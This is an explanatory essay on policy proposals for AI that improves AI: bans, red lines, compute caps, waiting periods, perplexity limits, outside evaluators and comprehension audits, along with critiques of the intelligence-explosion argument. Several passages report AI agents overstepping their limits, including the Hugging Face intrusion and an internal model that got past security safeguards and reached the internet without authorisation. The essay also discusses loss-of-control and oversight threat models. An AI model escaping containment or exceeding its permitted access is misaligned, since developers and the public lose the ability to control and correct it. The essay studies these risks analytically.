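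These probabilities are all personal judgements. Christiano described his September figures as subjective beliefs and did not claim to have a model that gives precise or stable estimates. The estimates also concern different events. Hubinger's is for everyone dying within ten years, while Christiano's are for loss of control within one year or three. In Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Hinton endorses a 10 per cent risk of extinction as "a not unreasonable estimate" but does not measure it separately. Agreement among people who know the technology this well is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not show that a ban is the right response. In his September statement, Christiano asked for stronger safeguards, shared evidence, and slower development where necessary.

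### Five proposals for a ban

The first of the main proposals dates from March 2024, when a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) lists several *red lines*, limits that developers and governments should agree not to cross. One forbids AI to copy or improve itself without human approval. The signatories listed in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* include Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University.

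Aguirre's essay followed in March 2025. That October, the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, called for a prohibition. Scher and colleagues presented their draft agreement at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). On 28 September 2026, FLI's policy director responded to a call by heads of state for international control of frontier AI with *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), which asked countries to press companies to limit RSI immediately.

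| Proposal | What it would restrict | For how long | What would lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | AI copying or improving itself, or creating systems at least as capable, without human approval and help | No end date | Human approval and help in each case |
| Closing the gates to AGI | AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and computing above fixed caps | No fixed date | Enough scientific understanding and capacity to govern it, then a deliberate choice by humanity as a whole |
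| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | No fixed date | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| Draft agreement | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Potentially decades | Solutions to the critical alignment problems |
| FLI statement | Use of RSI, to an unspecified degree | No fixed date | Research that makes RSI safe |

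The Beijing clause covers what a system is *able* to do, so a system with the skill to improve itself alone would breach it even without using that skill. The clause also covers a model that trains a successor. IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show by tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines. At an IDAIS meeting in 2023, Stuart Russell said that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop," as quoted in Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. A later meeting in Venice, whose statement appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, asked developers to demonstrate this to their national authorities.

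However, the IDAIS statement is not binding. It also draws a line against AI that can carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face at least came close to that line, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether they had crossed it.

Aguirre would forbid a combination of three properties. He would still allow a system that is superhuman in one field, as AlphaGo Zero was at Go, because it is narrow. He wants developers to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. He would cap the computing used to train a system, to limit how powerful it becomes, and the computing used to operate it, to limit how fast it runs. Companies that combined all three properties would also face strict liability, which means they would pay for any harm even if they had not been careless.

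Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and neither for smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The agreement would therefore stop developers from repeating runs that companies have already completed, but people could keep using existing models.

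The draft also bars anyone from keeping AI chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, they would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit but only about a week to pass 10²². A small hidden cluster could therefore escape monitoring quite easily but would have trouble breaking the ban itself.

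A limit on computing weakens over time because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, so Scher and colleagues would also forbid some research, as governments already do with nuclear and chemical weapons. They want these restrictions to be as narrow as possible. They accept that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, create openings for authoritarian abuse, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist. Some politicians do now want a ban, however. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, from November 2026, US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari calls on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

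The conditions for lifting these bans are vaguer than the bans themselves. Brakel does not specify who would decide that the research on RSI had been done, and "broad scientific consensus" leaves room for argument about which scientists count. If, as MIRI argues, the hardest alignment problems appear only in very capable systems, researchers under a ban would have no such systems to study and might never get the evidence needed to lift it. They could still work on theory and experiment on existing models, which might be enough, though MIRI's argument gives a reason to doubt it.

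Christiano's November proposal has a clearer end point. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is strong enough to prevent theft. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety, a thief could race ahead using its methods. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He estimates that fixing this would take at least months and possibly a year. Outsiders can already test a company's security, unlike the safety of superintelligence.

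### The difficulty of drawing the line

Any ban on self-improvement has to distinguish it from ordinary AI development, in which AI already plays a large part. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Banning all such help would outlaw normal practice, but a ban that applied only once people were no longer involved at all might come too late to prevent what its supporters fear.

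Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, discussed automated AI research with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. According to their abstract, 20 called it one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, count only 14 in the first paper's chart who rated it a serious or primary risk. The difference may arise because an AI model sorted the answers for the charts, while Field identified the themes by hand.

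Both counts are majorities, but the group is unusual. The interviewers invited 182 people. Of the 25 who took part, ten came through personal recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts made at a training programme for AI safety researchers. The interviews are therefore better evidence about people who have thought hard about the subject than about AI researchers in general. The most common worry, raised in 18 interviews, was that automated research would amplify every other risk from AI.

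The participants shared the worry but did not agree on red lines. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. Anyone with the right records can check the proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, but a dangerous system might stay below it and a harmless one might exceed it. The Beijing clause describes the danger much more directly, but no instrument can measure that danger.

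Other participants doubted that anyone could enforce a red line. One researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. A red line is also hard to time, because it blocks useful work if drawn too early and has no effect if drawn too late. Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as a duty to report how far automation has gone. A former frontier-company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This partly defends them, because a company that badly wants to proceed will find it harder to argue its way around a crude rule than a subtle one.

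Supporters of a ban can reply that a limit doesn't have to match the danger exactly. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They set their limit low because they think one set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. Drink-driving laws similarly measure alcohol instead of bad driving. But the effect of a given amount of alcohol stays much the same from year to year, while a given amount of computing produces increasingly capable systems. The agreement would therefore need regular revision, and it would have to rely heavily on its less precise limits on research.

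Another reply is to regulate who controls the process without restricting the use of AI tools. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, criticises policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a disease. But it supports laws worldwide to stop AI from controlling the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, which is much the same as what the Beijing signatories want.

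Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means nothing if the person giving it does not understand the work. When Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" a task, a person has supervised and approved the result but need not have understood it. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who admits that he barely looks at raw code any more. They propose a *comprehension audit*, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research and the people responsible must explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. If the people responsible fail, they must stop work on that research, and on any release that depends on it, until they have corrected the failure.

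With such an audit, a company could be found to fail the Beijing test without anyone having to define self-improvement. But its staff would have to show a deep understanding only of the design, the code and the process. They would not have to explain the root causes of the model's behaviour, because the current science of deep learning does not make that possible. A team could pass without knowing what goals its model had learned, and that ignorance worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

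## The case for continuing under speed limits and checks

Some people accept most of the warnings used to argue for a ban but still want development to continue, no faster than people can understand and test its results. They think developers can learn to build these systems safely by studying the ones they have, and they doubt that every company and country would obey a ban.

An early version of this view dates from January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and other scholars to a conference at Asilomar, California. The organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, were among those who signed them.

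Two of the principles are relevant to untaught capabilities. Because experts don't agree, the principle on "capability caution" advises people to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". This rules out plans that depend on superintelligence never arriving, though it doesn't predict that it will arrive. The principle on recursive self-improvement requires developers to apply "strict safety and control measures" to systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity.

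The Asilomar signatories thus allowed self-improvement under strict measures, but they didn't specify which measures count as strict or who checks them. Because the principle covers systems "designed" to self-improve, it could also miss a coding agent that a company builds for ordinary software work but that can do AI research. Most of the 2026 proposals try to fill in these details.

### Why the companies began to ask for less speed

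In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described three possible futures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the first, progress levels off, perhaps because good research judgment doesn't come from more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. This would give societies the most time to adapt, but Favaro and Clark think it unlikely because every ability Anthropic can measure has so far followed the same upward curve. In the second, AI does most of the work of developing AI while people choose the directions and judge the results. They believe the industry is probably heading there. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends on computing power and how efficiently the systems use it. Favaro and Clark are least certain about alignment in this case. Models might solve the problem, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't, but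 small faults might also grow from one generation to the next until people lost control.

In the middle future, the work that people still do naturally limits the pace of development. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a job that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly, the job would go only ten times faster, because people would still need as long as before for the remaining tenth. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck of this kind. Slow review is a commercial cost, but it is the step to protect for anyone who wants people to understand what they are building.

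Anthropic expects that it would slow down or stop for a time if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if everyone could verify it. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Verification would be difficult because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic has promised research on this, but until somebody works out how to verify a pause, its offer doesn't oblige it to do anything. A pause by one company could begin at once, but Favaro and Clark think it would mainly change which company is ahead.

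In July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Reece (2026) quotes their claim that society may need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks". According to *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the signatories asked for government support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for this. The group uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability appears in a country or worldwide. The signatories were asking for less than a slowdown, since someone can want the option to buy time without believing that it should be used now.

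OpenAI's leaders also became more cautious. In October 2025 the company announced that it wanted an AI system that could do research entirely on its own by March 2028. In a later post, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, Altman and Pachocki wrote of people and machines working in "tandem" and called for an international body that could slow frontier development. In September 2026, however, OpenAI still named March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher.

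On 6 September Pachocki published "An Alien Mind", an essay urging extreme caution. He wanted companies to slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Constantin (2026) points out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on the same day OpenAI reported that its agents did 3.1 workdays of labour for every human workday, by the company's own count.

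Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was playing a growing part in building the next generation. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

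He also explains why he saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any serious degree, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show the faults that matter. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists, among his uses for the time, more careful operations, longer testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

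Amodei and MIRI disagree about how much researchers can learn from today's systems. If MIRI is right that the hardest problems appear only later, two more years of work with present models will achieve much less than Amodei hopes.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the world would lose great benefits, and he believes that people can build AI safely. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation for that last belief. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. This is a good test because it removes the worry about authoritarian states, leaving only Amodei's other two reasons.

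### Thresholds for AI that improves AI

With a capability threshold, a developer names a dangerous ability in advance, tests for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a collective version. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work until adequate precautions were in place. The frameworks the main companies have adopted are weaker in this respect because each company makes promises only about itself.

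The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time each took in 2024. At Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

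Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, separates AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress from AI that can fully replace any Google team working on AI at about the same cost. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers.

A threshold based on the speed of progress takes effect late. In OpenAI's example, a fifth of the 2024 time is about four weeks per generation, so several months at that rate would produce at least three new generations of models before the measurement was complete. OpenAI could recognise a superhuman research scientist sooner, but no agreed test for one exists. The company also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Axios reported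 in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so these definitions may change.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends vague commitments of this kind. Thorough research on AI risk could take decades, so he wants companies to adopt rough rules early and improve them through use, as they do with their products. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their rules and whether they settle the open questions. This is sensible when each revision makes a rule more exact, but it doesn't help when a company loosens a rule just as it starts to constrain the company, and outsiders may struggle to tell the two kinds of revision apart.

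Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei now wants thresholds in law. Companies would have to assess risks before they train a new frontier model, before they use it internally, and before they release it. A government agency or an approved outside body would test the models, and the authorities could block training or use if the safeguards fell short. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei considered capping the computing power companies devote to raising capabilities, but prefers banning models that reach a given level of capability without matching safeguards.

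The rule about internal use matters a great deal for self-improvement because a model can help build its successor for months without any customer seeing it, and a test before release would come too late. But thezvi doubts that written risk reports would bind a company that wanted to get around them. He notes that Anthropic already writes one framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on AI safety, and keeps a separate policy.

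### Outsiders with employee-level access

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside expert who works inside a company, with an employee's access, and checks its safety practice. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting a team of them and named METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, as a suitable body. The evaluators would check that the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Because they would be there all the time, not only when a model reaches a threshold or launches, they could also confirm whether a company that has promised to slow down is doing so.

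Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly treats this as support for the argument without any commitment to a policy.

In practice, the companies have delivered less than was promised. According to thezvi, they have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access of an employee, because they also have trade secrets to protect. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But bank supervisors have legal authority, while a voluntary evaluator depends on an invitation and can report a problem but cannot order anyone to stop. Amodei's proposed law would make access compulsory, but a small team still could not follow everything that a company's agents do in a day.

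In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, in which a company's own staff must explain their AI-made research or stop work on it. These audits are the most direct attempt to keep development within the limits of human understanding, since a team that wants to go faster must first understand more of its research.

Audits cover only a sample of projects. If AI output grows tenfold while the number of audits stays the same, each project is a tenth as likely to be audited. People can also study an AI-written explanation beforehand and repeat it convincingly. Follow-up questions would catch some of this, provided the auditor understands the research at least as well as the team does.

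### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

A *waiting period* is a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to set it at roughly 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than their predecessors, and to let the responsible agency extend it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period for models that advance the frontier. During that time, it may use a new model for safety and security research once it has judged the model safe for internal use. UA.News reports that Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

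The effect depends on how long it takes to build a model. Suppose that each model does all the work of building the next, and that this work cannot start until the wait is over. If building takes *b* days and the wait lasts *w* days, a company produces 365 / (*b* + *w*) generations a year.

| Wait after training | Generations a year, 60-day build | Generations a year, 10-day build |
|---|---|---|
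| None | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 4.9 | 15.2 |
| 60 days | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 90 days | 2.4 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait reduces the number of generations by about a fifth if each takes 60 days to build, and by well over half if each takes 10, because the wait takes up a larger share of each cycle as building gets faster. The wait also limits how many generations are possible. Even if AI could build a successor instantly, a 14-day wait would allow no more than 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait no more than four. The rule therefore slows development only slightly when building is slow, and restrains it most in a runaway process.

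The trial is also much weaker than the proposal, with a wait of 14 days instead of 60 to 90. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* presents this gap as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic to keep pace with its rivals. Amodei replies that the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from starting on the next generation at once. He is right about the second point, but a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, leaving reviewers only two weeks for each.

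A wait limits the number of generations but not how much each one improves on the last. In the 10-day case, suppose that every generation is 5 per cent better than the last on some measure. After a year without waits, the models would be about six times better. A company with a 90-day wait could reach the same point in a year with fewer than four generations if each was about 63 per cent better than the last. It might try this by using more computing power for each generation, and larger jumps could be harder to check than small ones.

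The hypothetical also leaves out that, while the newest model waits, a company can keep using a previous model whose wait has ended to work on new training methods. The real effect would therefore be smaller than in the table. The exemption for safety research also needs monitoring, because work that makes a model follow instructions better can make it more capable. The wait does not limit what a model does outside AI research, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

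A waiting period can also end without the model having passed any test. Business Standard notes that there is no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help to train its successor. Without one, an agency with the power to extend the wait would have little basis for refusing a company that asked to proceed on day 91.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, regardless of how fast it develops. They call for this in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published hours after Amodei's second essay. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it became too intelligent for people to understand, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains. Solving alignment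 would therefore not remove the need for a limit, a point on which they agree with Aguirre, who wants a ban.

The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the criteria for the first would concern whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman add that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Outsiders cannot test this statement of intent in advance.

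They propose measuring progress towards a threshold with *perplexity*, alongside other tests. Pachocki had argued for using perplexity on 22 November. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of that loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. Exame reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5.

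According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki favours this measure because he thinks that most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict vast amounts of data, while later training brings out what is already there. He wants developers to agree not to go beyond a set score until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which search a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he does not settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

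The measure has problems, some of which Pachocki acknowledges. Companies test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Later training can make a model much more capable without changing the score from the first stage. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because the test uses the company's private code. Perplexity compares a model with a body of text, but a limit relative to people needs a human reference point. A model might predict code extremely well and still be poor at planning, or the reverse, so its score would not measure how far its decisions had moved beyond human understanding.

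Altman and Brockman give governments no specific role. They also do not say where the first limit would be or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. Amodei has welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common scale. But he wants the law to decide when a company must stop, while OpenAI relies on agreement between companies.

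### What the companies have actually done

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, both times after its agents had exceeded their limits. Axios reported on 18 August that, after the Hugging Face attack, the company had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it calls a "real competitive cost". Exame, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI also abandoned the release of a GPT-6 Astra successor that had done worse in safety tests.

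Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It says the delay was not a response to any incident. Amodei promises to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the safeguards by then. The company says it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models on tightly restricted computers to make the models harder to steal.

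Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei accepts that it will make up some, but not all, of the lost time. The delay therefore postpones one large training run but doesn't stop the search for better methods, including AI-assisted research. Fixing thousands of security flaws is useful whatever one thinks of the delay. Only testing by outsiders will show whether the next model is also better aligned.

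Reuters also reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. But according to InfoCom, the company had released two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, so the pause was either brief or began after that. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they mean to slow frontier development without stopping it. That is consistent with what Amodei proposed, but critics such as US congressman Greg Casar object to it. Casar, who supports a bill to ban superintelligence, replied to the essay that "Laws are better," as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

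Anthropic has also weakened its most important promise of restraint. Its safety policy used to commit it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is consistent with Favaro and Clark's view that stopping alone achieves little, but it removes the commitment when competition is closest, which is when a company has the strongest reason to cut corners. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He attached no condition about rivals, though the promise still depends on Anthropic's own belief.

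## The case against treating self-taught capabilities as a special danger

Some critics oppose both bans and speed limits because they doubt that learning without instruction makes an AI system especially dangerous. They have four main objections, some of which conflict. For example, the engineer K. Eric Drexler expects AI to speed up its own development enormously, while the philosopher David Thorstad sees little reason to expect that. Advocates of restraint therefore have to answer each objection separately, but critics cannot combine all four into a single argument.

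### Harm depends on what a system can reach

Two AI systems that can find flaws in a bank's software are equally useful to a thief, even if engineers trained one to do it and the other picked up the skill by accident. AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level without endangering anyone, while people deliberately write harmful software every day. If harm comes from how people use a system and what it can reach, a law that regulates systems by how they learned would cover many harmless ones and miss many dangerous ones.

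Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal." They distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or its ability to change the world around it. A model gains power when people build it into products, give it permissions and act on its output. Each of these steps takes time and leaves room for control. They argue that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind what the technology can do.

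Narayanan gave one reason for the lag in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* His team tested models that three frontier companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. An agent that is 70 per cent accurate may succeed every time on seven tasks in ten, and a company can then give it those seven. Or it may fail three times in ten on any task, and a company then cannot safely leave it alone with any of them. Narayanan found that the usual tests do not distinguish between these cases.

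The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI really is normal. He accepted much of the economic argument but thought the dangers were different, because AI develops abilities that even its developers do not know about. He believed this justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

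They would rather invest in *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their best example is software security. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail, have been better than humans at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them too, with the advantage of full access to their own systems. Similarly, someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders would help wherever the information came from. This is a good answer to Thompson, because some defences work against abilities that nobody has foreseen. For example, a hospital that fixes its software promptly and keeps backups is safer from human criminals and from both old and new AI systems.

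Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect an easy transition. They recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and say schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly.

The best reply is that the origin of an ability affects how much warning people get. Engineers who set out to build a hacking tool know what to test and can alert defenders before they release it. They can't do this for an ability they haven't noticed, and defenders such as hospitals need time to improve their defences.

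The distinction between capability and power also works best when people decide what a system can access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got onto the internet without permission. Their having some hacking skills was unsurprising, but OpenAI had not planned for them to coordinate. Still, better containment would have stopped them however they had learned to hack, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's point.

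Kapoor and Narayanan's case against government action is also weaker for loss of control than for misuse, the subject of their reply to Thompson. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A rule that restricts a toolmaker because of what criminals might do meets the second criterion, but if a company's own agents escape, the company is responsible. A waiting period that Congress passed would be precautionary but otherwise fairly ordinary. Kapoor and Narayanan support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, so on these points they are close to those who want speed limits.

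### Why an intelligence explosion might not happen

Many arguments for special rules assume that self-improvement could become a runaway process. Thorstad objects that this would require growth to keep accelerating until machines are far beyond people, and that fast growth usually stops. In 1960, when world population was growing faster and faster, a well-known model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projection he cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion.

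Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt the growth assumption. It is an extraordinary claim, so it needs unusually strong evidence. Good ideas also become harder to find because people find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. A single slow step can hold up the whole process, as human review now does for AI-written code. Growth also faces physical limits, since the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

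His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

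Thorstad also examines a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of making further gains. If effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*, because the system does the research, then the course of improvement depends entirely on the difficulty, as the table shows, with *k* as a constant.

| Difficulty of further gains | Rate of improvement | Result |
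|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | *kI* | Exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time |
| Falls in proportion to 1/*I* | *kI*² | Growth that becomes infinite at a finite date |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | *k* | The same gain every year |

Bostrom's intelligence explosion depends on intelligence becoming easier to improve. In his example, intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. To support this, he supposes that capacity has doubled every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, under a constant research effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. Economists found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending vastly more. Moore's law therefore suggests that improvements become harder, which would not produce an explosion.

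This is a strong criticism of Bostrom's argument, but it does not show that an explosion is impossible, and Thorstad does not claim that it does. He also allows that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder progress "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Such a modest advance might outpace human review, even if growth then levelled off.

Thorstad recognises that some arguments for catastrophic risk do not depend on an intelligence explosion. He thinks these arguments are harder to defend, because slower progress gives people time to react, proponents must explain credibly how less powerful systems could cause a catastrophe, and distant dangers are less urgent. The point about urgency has weakened most, because researchers inside the leading companies now expect AI to do most AI research within a few years.

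Results up to 2026 have also weakened his claim about linear gains. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and said that none had done so. METR now has a candidate, which is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. According to Outlook Business, the length of the tasks Claude models could complete grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours in April 2026, a 180-fold increase in 25 months. METR's usual standard is success in half of all attempts, so the measure does not resolve Narayanan's worry about reliability. Spending on computing also grew very fast over the same period. Exponential inputs have therefore produced more than linear gains on this measure, but this does not show that growth will keep accelerating.

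The claim about bottlenecks has held up better. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, accepts that models are becoming central to the development of their successors. But an explosion also requires each generation to bring a larger gain than the last, with no loss of efficiency, and the essay predicts that friction will make progress look closer to linear. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that a million AI researchers help only if someone can divide the work among them. Methods for dividing up research have mostly improved fast enough in the past, but they might not if the workforce grew suddenly.

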